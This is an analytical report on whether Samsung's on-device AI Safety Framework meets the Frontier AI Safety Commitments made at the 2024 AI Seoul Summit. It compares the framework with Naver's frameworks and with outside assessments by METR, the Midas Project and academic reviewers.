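The promise is part of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the UK and South Korean governments secured on the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the 16 signatories, which include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Samsung and the internet company Naver were the only ones from Korea. Samsung had also taken part in the first summit of the series, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. That summit ended with a declaration on further discussion and research, and companies agreed to much more in Seoul.

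It applies only to "frontier AI". *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024, archived in AGORA) defines this as general-purpose AI that can handle many kinds of task and is at least as capable as the most advanced models. Because this standard rises as models improve, a model that counted as frontier AI in 2024 could fall outside the definition two years later without having become any less dangerous.

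A company with frontier AI must assess its risks throughout the model's life, including before release. It must also set thresholds in advance for the level of severe risk it would consider intolerable unless mitigated, explain how it chose them, and give specific examples of situations that would cross them. It must describe how it will keep risks below the thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches one. If it cannot bring the risk back down, it must not develop or deploy the model.

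The text does not list the severe risks it refers to. Most of the policies companies have since written deal with AI that could help people make biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or automate AI research, as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) shows. METR, a non-profit that studies the safety of frontier models, quotes a threshold from Anthropic, for example, which promised stronger safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with only a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

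The signatories also agreed to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the next summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The commitments are voluntary, and the text provides no penalty for a company that ignores them.

### The Business Pledge of the following day

On 22 May, at a side event of the summit, Samsung and 13 other companies announced a second set of promises, the Seoul AI Business Pledge (The Korea Times' *Global tech giants call for responsible AI development at Seoul forum*). The pledge is broader and easier to keep. Its signatories promised to work on ways of marking AI-generated content, collaborate with small companies, train people and make AI services useful to vulnerable groups. On safety, they promised internal policies for finding risks, using evaluation results in development and responding to incidents. The full text ("The World and Japan"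 Database's *Seoul AI Business Pledge*, 2024) sets no thresholds or Paris deadline, and it does not require companies to hold back a model or publish a framework.

Samsung's AI ethics page says the company joined the Business Pledge in Seoul, attended the Paris summit, and fulfilled its commitments under the pledge, "including the announcement of its AI Safety Framework". The page does not mention the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, even though they were the ones that called for a published framework by the Paris summit. Samsung therefore credits the framework to the less demanding of its two promises.

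The framework fits the Business Pledge better than the Frontier Commitments. It describes how Samsung finds risks and passes the results to developers, although it contains little about incidents after a product's release. But the pledge does not replace the commitments. Its signatories recognised them by name and promised to work in line with them, as the text in "The World and Japan" Database shows.

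### What the framework contains

Samsung's *AI Safety Framework* is undated. Samsung's ethics page gives its date as February 2025, and METR was linking to the document by March 2025.

The framework is about on-device AI in consumer electronics. Samsung says it wants this AI to be safe in order to protect users' privacy, keep the system reliable and reduce the risk of malicious attacks. The framework does not specify whether the same process applies to features that run on remote servers.

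The first of the framework's two processes is data and model governance. Before collecting data, staff specify what they need and assess its quality and risks. They then monitor the collection, verify the data, keep records and register the result. After that, a data card tracks how the data is used. For models, Samsung uses model cards, a safety checklist and an assessment against its three AI Ethics Principles.

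The second process is safety evaluation and red teaming. Samsung tests every model for safety on public benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, to measure toxicity, bias, truthfulness and general reliability. Public benchmarks allow comparison between models, but developers can also tune a model to do well on them. Samsung does not name the benchmarks it uses or publish any scores.

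Red teaming has four phases:

- **Planning:** the testers meet the model's developers, decide which threats to consider, and set the goals, scope and resources of the test.
- **Analysis and design:** they assess the model's risks, choose benchmarks and reference models, and design hostile tests to expose weaknesses.
- **Evaluation and testing:** they compare the model with the reference models and attack it by hand and with automated tools, in an environment isolated from live products. Developers receive interim reports.
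- **Operation and maintenance:** after the final report, the developers choose a remedy, and the testers plan a second assessment to check that it worked.

This is a sensible way to find faults in a phone's AI. The second assessment is particularly useful because a fix for one weakness can fail or create another. Comparison with the reference models is a less certain safeguard. If those models all give harmful answers to the same question, a new model could match them and still be unsafe. Samsung also does not say how well a model must do to pass.

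The framework's closest equivalent to a stop condition is in the last phase, where the possible remedies include retraining the model or "selecting a more safe model to deploy". Developers could therefore drop a model that did badly, but the framework does not require them to. It also does not specify who decides if the developers and testers disagree.

Four components support the two processes. "Model and system" covers periodic checks throughout a model's life, and "data platform" covers the secure handling of data. The other two are technical tools for monitoring and evaluation, and internal policies on the use of data and models. The AI Strategy Team manages the work with other departments and updates the processes when laws change.

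### The framework against the Seoul text

The table compares the framework with the duty to publish and the eight numbered commitments. It covers only what Samsung has put in the framework, and the company may do more internally.

| Duty in the Seoul text | What the framework offers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework on severe risks before the Paris summit | A framework in February 2025, but on ordinary device safety | Partly met |
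| I. Assess risks throughout a model's life | A safety assessment for every model and periodic checks, with no mention of severe risks | Partly met |
| II. Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Nothing | Absent |
| III. Explain how mitigations will keep risks within the thresholds | Retraining or a safer model, but no threshold to stay within | Partly met |
| IV. Say what happens at a threshold, including holding back a model | Nothing | Absent |
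| V. Keep investing in better assessment and mitigation | Process updates when laws change, but no promise to invest | Partly met |
| VI. Assign roles, responsibilities and resources | A role for the AI Strategy Team, but no final decision-maker or resources | Partly met |
| VII. Tell the public how the company is carrying this out | A description of the process, but no results | Partly met |
| VIII. Explain how, if at all, outsiders take part | Nothing | Absent |

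Samsung meets none of the nine in full. The missing thresholds matter most, because commitments III to V all refer back to them. Without a threshold, an outsider cannot say that a model should not have been released. Commitment VIII would have been the easiest to meet, because the words "if at all" allowed Samsung to comply by stating that no outsiders were involved.

In June 2026, Samsung's ethics page still referred to the AI Safety Framework and mentioned no later version. Its list of risks to test for included misuse and "dangerous information", neither of which the framework names. "Dangerous information" could mean anything from bad medical advice to instructions for making a weapon.

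### How outsiders classed it

*Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's index of the policies that companies published after Seoul, lists twelve, followed by six signatories that have published nothing. Samsung and IBM appear in neither group. METR notes separately that IBM summarised its existing practices and that Samsung published "an on-device AI Safety Framework". The March 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* had already listed both companies in a footnote as having published "similar documents" in response to the Frontier Commitments, and the December edition kept them there.

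METR does not explain the separation. The narrow subject of Samsung's policy is a likelier reason than its lack of thresholds. That lack cannot be the only reason, because METR also found no capability thresholds in three of the twelve listed policies, those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It did not score a Samsung policy or list Samsung among the six companies that failed to publish one. Scores were generally low, with a median of 18% and a high of 34%, for Anthropic. Companies that do have frontier models have also left many of these duties vague.

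Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025) are stricter in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, counting eight of the 20 eventual signatories as having failed to honour the commitment. They do not name Samsung in that passage, but if they accept the same twelve policies as METR, Samsung must be one of the eight.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the original 16 signatories soon after the deadline. It announced that ten had not fully met the commitment, that six had received an F, and that the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. Neither the announcement nor *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, gives Samsung's grade. The ITU report summarises the results as six companies that fully met the commitments, four that partly did and six that fell short.

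Samsung may well have been one of the six that received an F. Six of the original signatories, including Samsung, are missing from METR's list of twelve. However, the Midas Project used its own criteria and could have given Samsung some credit just for publishing a document.

### Naver's framework

Naver, the other Korean signatory, is a useful comparison because it also builds AI mainly for everyday consumer services. It published its *AI Safety Framework* on 17 June 2024, less than four weeks after the summit and about eight months before Samsung published its own.

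Naver addressed two severe risks. The first was loss of control, which it defined as AI causing "severe disempowerment of the human species". To monitor this risk, it aimed to evaluate its most capable systems every three months, or sooner if performance increased sixfold. The amount of computing power could indicate such an increase. The second risk was misuse, such as the development of biochemical weapons. To address misuse, Naver sorted systems by their purpose and their need for safeguards. It would withhold a general-purpose system until it had added the necessary safeguards, and would not deploy a special-purpose system with a high need for them. The board or its risk management committee made the final decision.

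Naver did not specify what test result would put a system in the "do not deploy" category, and Stelling and colleagues gave its framework 10%, the second-lowest score of the twelve. But the framework did name severe risks and a condition for holding back a system, and it was only a few pages longer than Samsung's.

Naver has since moved towards Samsung's approach. Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), published on 7 July, concerns the safety of services rather than frontier models. It develops the earlier material on misuse but no longer sets out the risk of losing control. For the highest-risk services, it requires an impact assessment before launch and further evaluations afterwards, whereas the old version ruled out deployment. Naver attributed the new direction to its growing use of AI in services, the practice of combining several models, and South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took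 effect on 22 January 2026. It did not explain why it dropped loss of control. Naver's board still has the final say, while Samsung's framework gives its board no role.

### Do the commitments apply to Samsung's models?

Samsung has a good defence, because the Seoul text explicitly limits its references to AI models and systems to frontier AI. A model that runs on a phone is limited by the phone's memory and battery life, so it is very unlikely to match the best models in data centres. Its most likely harms are the ones Samsung tests for, such as a biased answer, a false summary or a leak of private data. A threshold for helping to build biological weapons would add little to the safety of a home appliance. If Samsung has no frontier AI, most of the gaps in the table concern commitments that never applied to it, and a short document on device safety is a proportionate response.

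The available evidence on Samsung's larger models also supports this defence. Samsung gave staff access to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in 2026, although it had its own model, Samsung Gauss. It would have had less reason to do so if Gauss had matched those three. This evidence is indirect, since companies also buy outside tools for their features or price, but nothing public suggests that Gauss has ever been among the most advanced models.

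The defence does not explain why Samsung signed. LG AI Research, SK Telecom, KT and Kakao all joined the Business Pledge without signing the Frontier Commitments, and Samsung could have done the same. It may have expected to build frontier models later, or wanted to support a summit in its home country, at which its executive chairman, Lee Jae-yong, spoke by video. Either way, signing gave it some standing. The UK government described the 16 companies as the most significant in AI worldwide and announced that each would publish a framework with thresholds.

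A signatory without frontier AI could still have addressed severe risks briefly. Cohere, which builds AI for businesses, left nuclear and self-replication risks out of its framework but explained that it found the research on them too immature. METR offers an example framework for companies with "pre-frontier" AI. Samsung could have stated that its models did not meet the definition of frontier AI and said when it would start setting thresholds.

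Such a statement would matter more as on-device models improve. Because the definition is tied to the most advanced models of the day, a phone model could become as capable as the frontier models of 2024 and still fall outside it. Samsung would also find misuse harder to detect on a phone that works offline than on its own servers, so it would have to rely more on testing before release. The definition covers systems as well as models, so a Samsung product built on another company's frontier model might fall within it even if none of Samsung's own models did.

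Samsung already compares its models with reference models on safety. If it published a similar comparison of capabilities, outsiders could judge whether the Seoul commitments apply.
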